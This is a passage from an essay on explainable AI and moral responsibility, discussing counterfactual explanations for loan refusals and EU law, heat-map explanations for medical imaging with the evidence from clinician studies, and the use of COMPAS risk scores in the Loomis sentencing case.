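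The same reasoning applies to Herbert. If the system lists April's race, he can no longer plead ignorance. If it lists her university and postcode, whether he can plead ignorance depends on what else the company has told him. Suppose the company has run a test like Sharma's and found that the postcode is a strong indicator of race. If it tells Herbert the result, he should know what a large negative score for the postcode may mean, and he is to blame if he ignores it. If the managers who ordered the test don't tell him, he can still plead ignorance even though he has seen the feature scores, but the managers have no excuse.

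## Loan refusals and counterfactual explanations

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what would have got her the money, and may have little use for feature scores. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one with every automated decision, favourable or not. In the paper's example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells him that it would have lent to him if he had earned £45,000.

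They wanted the applicant to understand the refusal, have grounds for contesting it, and know what to change before applying again. She can do all this without knowing how the model works. None of these aims concerns the loan officer. Like Herbert, he can overrule the system but may lack the knowledge that would make it fair to blame him for a wrongful refusal. A counterfactual explanation that helps the applicant may not give him that knowledge.

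### Finding the smallest change

To train a model, a program adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit the training data. Wachter and colleagues instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data until the output changes. Write x for her actual data, x′ for an altered version, f for the model and y′ for the output she wanted. The program looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′).

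The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can settle on a change that isn't the smallest. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

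"Smallest" depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values for that feature typically lie from the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up plain differences, not squared ones, tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short. The choice has large effects. In a test on data about law students, unadjusted squared differences led the program to propose grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

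Consider a hypothetical lender whose model is simple enough to check by hand:

score = 10 × monthly income + 4 × years in current job − 2 × debt.

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant earns 3, has spent 2 years in her job and owes 5, so she scores 30 + 8 − 10 = 28.

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 4.2 | 42 + 8 − 10 = 40 | Approved |
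| Five years in the job | 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 | Approved |
| No debt | 30 + 8 − 0 = 38 | Refused |
| No debt and two and a half years in the job | 30 + 10 − 0 = 40 | Approved |

The lender could truthfully give her any of the three explanations that end in approval. Depending on which she hears, she might look for better pay, wait three years, or pay off her debt and reapply in six months. The last option may be the most practical, but a method that favours short explanations will tend to leave it out because it combines two changes.

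Whether the higher income or the longer wait is the smaller change depends on how much other customers' incomes and years in the job vary. If the median absolute deviation is 1 for income and 2 for years in the job, the distances are 1.2 and 1.5, so the higher income is the smaller change. If the deviation for years in the job is 4 instead, the wait has a distance of 0.75 and becomes the smaller change, although the applicant and the formula are the same.

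Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering what the person can change. The lender still chooses which counterfactuals to offer. If the lender expects complaints about how it treats people who have recently changed jobs, it can mention only income without saying anything false.

The method also treats the features as independent. Suppose the applicant follows the advice about income and finds a new job that pays 4.2. Her years in the job fall to zero, her score is 42 + 0 − 10 = 32, and the lender refuses her again. In a new job she would have to earn 5. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They add that counterfactuals can direct people to errors in their records, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. They suggest that a lender could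 calculate the effect of changing income and career together where the connection matters. Even then, the advice holds only while the lender keeps the same formula, and the lender may change it within three years.

### What the loan officer learns

When the data contain a mistake, a counterfactual can give the officer the knowledge that blame requires. Suppose he reads that an income of 4.2 would have been enough, and the payslip on his desk shows that the applicant earns 4.2. He now knows that the refusal was based on a wrong income figure, and he cannot claim ignorance if he lets the refusal stand.

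The explanation is much less useful to the officer when the data are right but the rule is unfair. A second lender might use the same formula but approve people from one wealthy district at a score of 25. The applicant lives elsewhere, so she still needs 40 and receives the same true explanation about her income. Someone in the wealthy district with identical pay, debt and time in the job would get the loan. The officer cannot tell from the explanation whether his lender favours that district.

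A counterfactual that changed her address would have alerted him. Wachter and colleagues found this kind of evidence in their test on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to receive an average prediction. For the three white students, the program changed only the exam score. For the two Black students, it changed the exam score and also changed their race to white. The change of race is useless as advice, but it would give a student strong grounds for complaint.

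Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. Feature scores have the same limitation. To find systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues prefer large-scale statistics to explanations of single decisions. A lender that wants to hold its officers responsible for unfair refusals would therefore also have to show them approval rates for different groups.

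An officer who knew every factor that affected a decision might still not know whether those factors should have counted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of a mortgage applicant who is told she was refused because she had no long-term loan history. The lender may use loan history because it indicates that someone handles credit responsibly. Or it may use it only because people with a long history tend to be affluent, which is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. In both cases, the counterfactual is that she would have got the mortgage if she had had a long-term loan history. Taylor argues that to judge the decision, we sometimes need to know someone's motive for letting a factor count.

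Taylor doubts there is a right to such explanations, even though there are good reasons to want them. With complex systems, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made a difference to the decision. Asking a machine for its motives may not make sense. And a right to this much information would subject banks to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, so its supporters would have to show that the benefit justifies the burden.

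The difficulty about motives is less serious for lending than it looks. A neural network has no motives, but people at the lender chose to use loan history, or approved a model that does, and an officer or a court can ask them why. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret, but a legislature can restrict that secrecy.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, whatever the cause. Outcome figures would expose the lender with the favoured district, and its officers would learn something from them that they could not learn from the applicant's counterfactual about income. The figures would not help one applicant decide whether to change jobs, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

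### The right to an explanation in European law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no binding right to explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding passage that helps courts interpret the law. The binding text entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this wording does give people "a genuine right to an explanation".

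The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had used.

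A court in Vienna had to decide what information the company owed CK, and appointed an expert, who proposed that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

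The Court of Justice chose a less technical standard. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For credit profiling, the Vienna court could decide that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result is clear enough. This comes close to recommending counterfactuals. In the invented example, however, one sentence about income would probably fall short, because it would not tell the applicant that the lender had also used her debt and her time in the job.

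The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A judge could therefore compare the applicant's treatment with that of other people, even if the applicant never sees their scores.

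The right applies to automated decisions, but a refusal signed by an officer can still be covered. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, cites the Court's 2023 judgment in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rule by having someone approve every score without review. But if an officer really weighs each application, the decision might fall outside the rule. Putting a human in charge, as Baum and colleagues recommend, could then weaken the applicant's legal claim to an explanation.

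A different law, the EU's AI Act, covers the officer's own need for information. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output". *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) criticises the Act for being vague about how much transparency is enough.

Scholars also disagree about whether an opaque system could ever satisfy a legal duty to give reasons. According to *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Waller, Waller and Yeung hold that reasons justifying a decision can come only from motivations, so a black-box system, which has none, cannot supply them. The article replies that human motives are hidden too, and that only the quality of the reasons matters.

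That reply is persuasive if the only question is whether good reasons support the decision. It fails for discrimination, since a bank could refuse someone because of her race and then give excellent reasons based on her debt. The Court's phrase "actually applied" also supports requiring a faithful explanation rather than a merely plausible one. The officer needs a faithful explanation too, for the same reason as Herbert.

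### Making sense of a refusal

An applicant may need an explanation even if she does not intend to sue or reapply. *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann 2025) describes "hermeneutic harm", the pain people suffer when they go a long time without being able to make sense of something that has happened to them. It adds to the original harm, as trauma can after a mugging. It arises when an event clashes with what someone expected of the world and she can revise neither her view of the event nor her expectations.

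In one of their examples, the owner of a small business with very good finances applies for a loan to expand. The bank's AI system refuses it, and the bank sends her a huge data file she doesn't know how to read. At a meeting, its technical staff name many of the features and some of the weightings, but they cannot tell her how particular parts of her application affected the result. In another version, the bank manager invites her in, explains the refusal using the details of her application, answers her objections and discusses other ways to borrow. She may then be able to make sense of the refusal even if she still thinks the bank's criteria are unfair.

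Rebera and colleagues think counterfactual methods could supply some of the manager's answers. They doubt an AI system could fully replace her, because she also shows the owner respect by taking the time to explain and listen. The manager is answerable for the refusal, as a data file cannot be. But she can give a proper account only if she understands the refusal herself, so the bank may help the owner most by first explaining the system's output to her.

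There is little evidence for hermeneutic harm in lending. Rebera and colleagues rely on invented cases and on research into much worse events, including a study of people whose relatives' murders remained unsolved. They accept that people brush off many minor harms, and a refused loan may often be one of them. They also hold that when a person is making sense of an event, whether an account is true matters less than whether it is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. A false explanation could therefore reconcile an applicant to her refusal. Her peace of mind would be valuable, but it would not close a responsibility gap if the person at fault remained unknown.

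### Blaming the system or the applicant

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima and three colleagues warn that explanations could even shift blame from the people who deserve it to the system itself or to the people whose cases the system decides.

Lima and colleagues start from the claim that people blame AI systems for harm, which has good evidence behind it. In a study of bail decisions, for example, participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima and colleagues then argue that explanations will increase this blame, because a system that presents reasons seems to act intentionally, or at least to be capable of deciding well. This second claim is an inference from theories of how people blame one another and from findings that people rely too much on systems that explain themselves.

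The claim about applicants has less support. Wachter and colleagues present counterfactuals as a way for people to influence future decisions. Lima and colleagues infer that applicants will appear to have control and therefore to bear some responsibility. Onlookers might say that the applicant in the example knew she needed an income of 4.2 and failed to get it. Lima and colleagues consider this control largely illusory, because someone who learns that she lacks collateral may have no way to get any. They cite evidence that people misuse explanations, but this does not show that others blame those people for the decision. Finally, they argue that developers could exploit these impressions to escape blame, since companies have the motive and the means to do so.

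Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested the claim about the system in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). In their first experiment, 209 Americans read about an AI system that rejected a software developer for a job. The system either gave no explanation, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. The explanation about experience did not change how much participants blamed the system, its developer or the company using it. The sexist explanation increased blame of the developer and the company, but not of the system. In a second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. Again, an ordinary explanation did not by itself increase blame.

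These results count against the prediction that explanations make people blame the machine. They also suggest that an explanation can help people blame the right parties if it openly reveals a wrong. But real explanations are rarely so blunt. The first experiment was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one. Lima and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. They did not ask their own participants how much they blamed the applicant or the patient, so the claim about the people affected remains untested.

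Blame can move to victims for other reasons. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36 per cent assigned some of it to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that a system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the system, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. The second time, the juror gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user.

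In 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the system, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Some of this would happen if jurors scaled up everyone's share equally, but in 27 per cent of cases the victim or the user received more than equal scaling would give them. None of the jurors saw an explanation of the system's output, so the experiment shows that blame can shift to victims, but not that counterfactual explanations would cause this.

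People who blame a machine may also hold its developer responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who saw the AI as the main cause of a harm still judged its developer causally responsible. Adding a developer to the story lowered causal ratings for the human user but hardly changed them for the AI.

The counterfactual method gives a one-sided account of a refusal because it holds the model fixed and varies only the facts about the applicant. The hypothetical lender would also have approved her if it had set the threshold at 28, or if it had awarded ten points for each year in a job instead of four. Those counterfactuals concern choices that people at the lender made. An officer who read them alongside the one about the applicant's income would know which decisions to question and could ask the people who made them for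 their reasons.

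## Reading medical images with heat maps

A hospital doctor examines a patient who is short of breath. An AI system has read his chest X-ray and reports pneumonia, and a heat map, or saliency map, colours the area of the image that most influenced this output. The doctor is better placed than the loan officer to check the output, because she can see the X-ray herself and knows how to read it. She can also reject the diagnosis or order another test, so she usually has control. If she treats the patient for the wrong disease, her only excuse is that she could not have known the diagnosis was wrong, and a heat map might take that excuse away.

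### How a program draws the map

The simplest heat maps measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Write S(x) for the model's pneumonia score on an X-ray x, and xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. The value of the map at that pixel is the gradient,

E(x)ᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is the change in the score per unit of brightness when the change is very small. A program could alter the pixels one at a time and record the scores, but it is faster to calculate all the gradients together by working backwards through the network. The program then colours each pixel by its gradient. Many maps ignore the sign, so the doctor sees where the score was sensitive but not whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower it.

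A gradient can be zero even for a part of the image that strongly affects the score. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of two patches, 0.8 and 0.6, but caps the score at 1. The sum is 1.4, so a small change to either patch leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are zero. Yet without the patches the score would be 0. A method called integrated gradients starts from a blank image, gradually brightens it into the real one, and averages the gradients along the way. In this example, the score rises until the image reaches 71 per cent of its full brightness and then stays flat, so the average gradient for each patch is 0.71. Multiplying this by each patch's brightness gives 0.57 for the first and 0.43 for the second, which add up to the score of 1.

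Grad-CAM, the most common method in studies with clinicians, works on a coarser scale. An image network turns the X-ray into a stack of small grids, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. If Aᵏ is the k-th grid and αₖ is the average gradient of the score over its cells, the map is

max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ),

calculated cell by cell. A cell is bright if it contains patterns that push the score up. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used a chest X-ray model whose grids have seven rows and seven columns. A map computed from them has only 49 cells to cover the whole chest.

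This coarseness is one reason a heat map may tell a doctor little, but even a sharper map would show only where the model was sensitive, not what it inferred there or whether the inference was sound. Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* describes an example from a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues, in which the map for a pneumonia diagnosis covered much of one quadrant of a lung. The system might have responded to a cloudy area where there should be air, which is a sign of pneumonia, but it might also have responded to the outline of the heart or to a texture from the way the hospital took the image. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that people tend to assume the system relied on whatever they would have looked for themselves.

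A heat map can still reveal a crude mistake. If the brightest area lies outside the body, over a label that the hospital prints on its X-rays, the doctor has good reason to distrust the output. But if the bright area is over the lung, the output could still be based on either relevant or irrelevant features there.

### Maps that ignore the model

Some heat maps do not even show where the model was sensitive. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the map each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise the shuffled labels. They compare this with assigning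 diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the map is the same as with the true labels, it cannot have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. It failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of a photograph of a bird, the bird remained recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

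Adebayo and colleagues explain that the bird is recognisable because integrated gradients and several related methods roughly multiply the gradient by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. They also found that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. An outline of a lung on an X-ray looks like a sensible thing for a diagnostic system to examine, so a doctor would have no reason to suspect that the map had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

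Newer methods can pass the first test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and reports that the maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. But researchers still use the failed methods. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM and two used guided backpropagation.

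Passing the test is a minimum requirement, since it shows that a map depends on what the model learned but not that the map is accurate or that a doctor will draw the right conclusion from it. Failing has clearer consequences for blame. A doctor who relied on a map that only traced outlines was misinformed and has a good excuse. The hospital that bought the display has a weaker excuse, because it could have asked the vendor about the test, which researchers published in 2018.

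### Clinicians and biased models

In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others, for example by training one to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

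Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the clinicians' accuracy was about 73 per cent without AI. Predictions from an accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help the clinicians recover, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

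To use such a map, a clinician has to know that thin bones indicate old age, suspect that the model has linked age with pneumonia, and conclude that its output might have been the same for an old patient with clear lungs. The crowd workers who judged loan applications similarly failed to infer an applicant's sex from a women's college. Clinicians know much more about bones and age than crowd workers know about colleges, so a lack of background knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. Jabbour suggests that clinicians also have to understand what the map means.

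If a clinician is culpable for missing an error that a competent person in her place would have noticed, a heat map removes her excuse only if it helps competent people notice errors. Jabbour and colleagues gave maps to 226 practising clinicians, and the maps did not protect them from the model's errors. So a hospital could not fairly blame a doctor for missing a bias just because a map was on her screen. It would have a better case if it had trained its staff to recognise signs of bias in the maps and had checked that the training worked.

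### Average accuracy and spotting errors

In their oversight framework, Gaube and colleagues separate two aims that studies often conflate. One is error detection, where the human identifies and overrides bad outputs. The other is synergy, where the human and the system together do better than either would alone. A study that reports only average accuracy can show progress towards synergy while the humans remain poor at detecting errors.

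An experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues illustrates the difference. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described it in a press release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The researchers asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice was correct in three-quarters of the readings. Some explanations drew a box around the suspected abnormality, and others showed similar images from earlier patients. The bottom row of the table combines the results, weighted by how often the advice was right.

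| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All readings | 75.5% | 70.5% |

On average, physicians who saw boxes scored five points higher. But when the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong too, and the researchers found no evidence that the kind of explanation made a difference. Physicians who saw boxes accepted the advice faster, even when it was wrong. Since no physician in this comparison worked without advice, we cannot tell how many of these errors they would have made anyway.

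Physicians' performance when the system's advice is wrong matters more for blame than their average performance, because that is when relying on the system harms patients. If physicians rarely detect these errors when shown a box, the box gives little reason to hold them responsible, even if the hospital is right to use boxes because they improve care overall.

Kayser and colleagues studied when explanations help and when they mislead. Their 85 participants, all doctors or medical students, each judged 80 chest X-rays with a system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant saw the system's finding alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for another 20, with a written explanation for another 20, and with both for the remaining 20. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained.

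Averaged over all the cases, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but it had opposite effects in different cases. When a correct finding was shown with a poor map, or a wrong finding with a good map, participants' accuracy was 4.9 per cent lower than without an explanation. In one case, the system wrongly reported bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly led participants to agree. In another, it wrongly reported a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

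A more faithful method would not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a map marks a diseased part of the lung, and the system did respond to that part but drew the wrong conclusion about the disease. The map is faithful and marks the right place, but it makes the error harder to see. The doctor needs to know what the system inferred from that area, which heat maps don't show.

Written explanations could in principle supply it, but in this experiment they led to over-reliance. When the finding was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 per cent less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7.3 per cent less accurate than those who saw both. Participants still liked the written explanations best. They judged the system with heat maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

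Clinicians' opinions are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation protects patients, yet researchers have relied on them heavily. Of the 22 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful for their work, 20 gave positive results. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong outputs to see whether clinicians would accept them. Two of these reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that reported harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the deliberately misclassified cases. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance, one by adding friction to the decision and the other by presenting contrasting explanations together. The second approach resembles the reason explanations that Baum and colleagues want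 for Herbert, which present considerations on both sides.

The evidence is thin overall. Almost two-thirds of the studies in the review involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In another, the only trial during live clinical work, 45 emergency physicians saw accurate predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

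Averages also hide differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when the clinicians saw a model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw explanations that combined heat maps with comparison images, but this further improvement could easily have been chance. Some participants did worse with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted which ones. The participants' confidence nevertheless rose slightly. A hospital that wants to hold its staff responsible for using explanations well would therefore have to test how each person responds to them.

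Physicians may sometimes sense that advice is wrong without help from the explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports on 19 intensive-care physicians who made prescribing decisions in a simulation. They looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but not noticeably longer at the explanations that came with the unsafe ones.

### Marks that show a doctor where to look

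The most favourable results come from experiments in which the mark on the image did not have to explain the system. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. On half the images, arrows pointed to the relevant area. With the arrows, physicians who were not radiologists performed 5.66 per cent better. Radiologists improved by 3.41 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

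Every suggested diagnosis was correct, so the researchers counted a physician as accurate whenever she agreed. The experiment cannot show whether the arrows improved her judgement or just made her more willing to accept advice. The researchers suspect that their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, because physicians in an earlier study with the same images often did.

A senior radiologist had placed the arrows, although about half of the participants believed the advice came from an AI system. The arrows therefore gave no information about how a system had reached its output. If they improved participants' judgement, they did so by directing attention to a part of the image that participants could then assess for themselves. A doctor who looks where the arrow points and sees a cloudy patch has her own evidence of pneumonia. She is responsible for her diagnosis in the ordinary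 way, and it no longer matters much why the system marked that spot.

This use of marks is valuable because doctors also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to check the same 50 head scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with an AI prediction, and one with a prediction and marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice reduced their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The marks made them less likely to reject correct advice, and helped most in difficult cases where there was bleeding. *Calibrating Reliance* reports both kinds of mistake among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, where AI advice raised average accuracy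 by only two percentage points.

A doctor who dismisses a correct warning can be as blameworthy as one who accepts a false one. If the system marks the bleeding on a scan and she does not bother to look, she cannot say she had no way of knowing, so the mark helps to close the responsibility gap. But when the system misses the bleeding, there is no mark to help in this way. The doctor has to search the whole scan as carefully as she would without the system, and its negative reading may make her less inclined to do so.

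### Whether the check comes in time

Robbins replies that a doctor does not need an explanation if she can verify the output with a biopsy or a later scan. This is convincing when the system reports a tumour and the hospital takes a biopsy before operating. A false alarm then puts the patient through an unnecessary biopsy and an anxious week, but the doctor discovers the error before deciding on surgery that could seriously harm him.

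A false reassurance is different, because whether anyone carries out the check may depend on the output. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* (Ferlito, Segers and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than human experts classifies it as benign. She trusts the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment starts too late. The diagnosis could have been verified from the start, but it was verified too late to improve the decision that depended on it.

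Even so, the radiologist may have known enough to be responsible. Suppose she first puts the chance of cancer at 30 per cent, and the system correctly classifies 90 per cent of malignant tumours and 90 per cent of benign ones. Among 1,000 such patients, 300 have cancer, and the system wrongly classifies 30 of them as benign. It correctly classifies 630 of the other 700 as benign. After a benign reading, the chance of cancer is therefore 30 in 660, or about 4.5 per cent. She can work this out without any explanation, as long as the system is as accurate on suspicious-looking tumours as on others. She knows that a fatal delay is more likely if she skips the biopsy, which satisfies Beckers's knowledge condition. Whether she is to blame depends on whether a 4.5 per cent risk of an untreated cancer justifies the discomfort, danger and cost of a biopsy.

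A heat map could matter here if it showed that the system had responded to something irrelevant, such as a ruler next to the tumour. The radiologist should then disregard the reading and return to her estimate of 30 per cent, which makes the case for a biopsy much stronger. If the map is bright over the tumour, she learns little, since the system must examine the tumour whether it classifies it rightly or wrongly. So when an output can be verified, an explanation is most useful while the doctor is deciding whether to verify it. The experiments give little reason to expect that doctors will use it well then.

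A second scan after a few months is a compromise between an immediate biopsy and no check. It comes early enough for a slow-growing tumour but perhaps not for a fast-growing one, and the doctor may not know which kind it is. In an emergency, there may be no time for further tests. The patients in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had acute respiratory failure, and a doctor may have to start treating such a patient before she is sure of the cause. If he gets worse, she learns that her diagnosis may have been wrong, but only after she has treated him for it.

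Checks that come too late to help one patient can still help later patients. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting a patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which people track a system's performance over many cases and have it retrained if necessary. Biopsies and later scans provide the data for systemic oversight, but only if the hospital collects them from the right patients.

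Suppose a system reads images of 1,000 lumps, of which 50 are malignant. It flags 100 lumps, including 40 of the malignant ones, and clears the other 900. If the hospital takes biopsies only of the flagged lumps, it will soon know that 60 were false alarms. It won't learn about the ten cancers it missed until those patients develop symptoms and come back, and some may go to a different hospital. Taking biopsies from a random tenth of the cleared patients would find one of the ten on average, but would find none about a third of the time. It would also put almost 90 healthy people through an unnecessary procedure. Contacting all 900 a year later would be safer and would probably reveal more of the missed cancers, though too late for some of those patients. A hospital that does neither is itself to blame for not knowing how many tumours its system misses, even if it sincerely believes that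 misses are rare.

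## Criminal sentencing with transparent models

Some judges rely on scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. They have time to think and the authority to disregard the score, so if nobody is responsible for an unjust sentence, the likely reason is again a lack of knowledge. A court that imprisons a man because he seems dangerous never learns whether he would have committed another crime if released. A hospital can follow up the patients its system has cleared, but a judge can hardly release prisoners at random to test a prediction.

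In criminal sentencing, developers could remove much of the ignorance about how a model works by publishing a formula short enough to read. Such a transparent model needs no separate explanation. But a judge who has read the whole formula may still not know whether it gives her a good reason to punish someone.

### The secret score in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report prepared for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe designed to help prison services place, supervise and treat offenders.

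The judge saw three bar charts rating Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three, and the judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

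Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody in the courtroom knew how it weighed the facts. Loomis could check a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including his twelve arrests, but he could not see how much each answer had added to his scores. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state.

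The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may consider them when looking for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, or when setting the conditions of supervision. She may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether he can live safely in the community. She must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest a bias against minorities, and that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

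A judge who has read these warnings can't claim that she thought COMPAS was infallible, but the warnings don't help her find out whether a particular score is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

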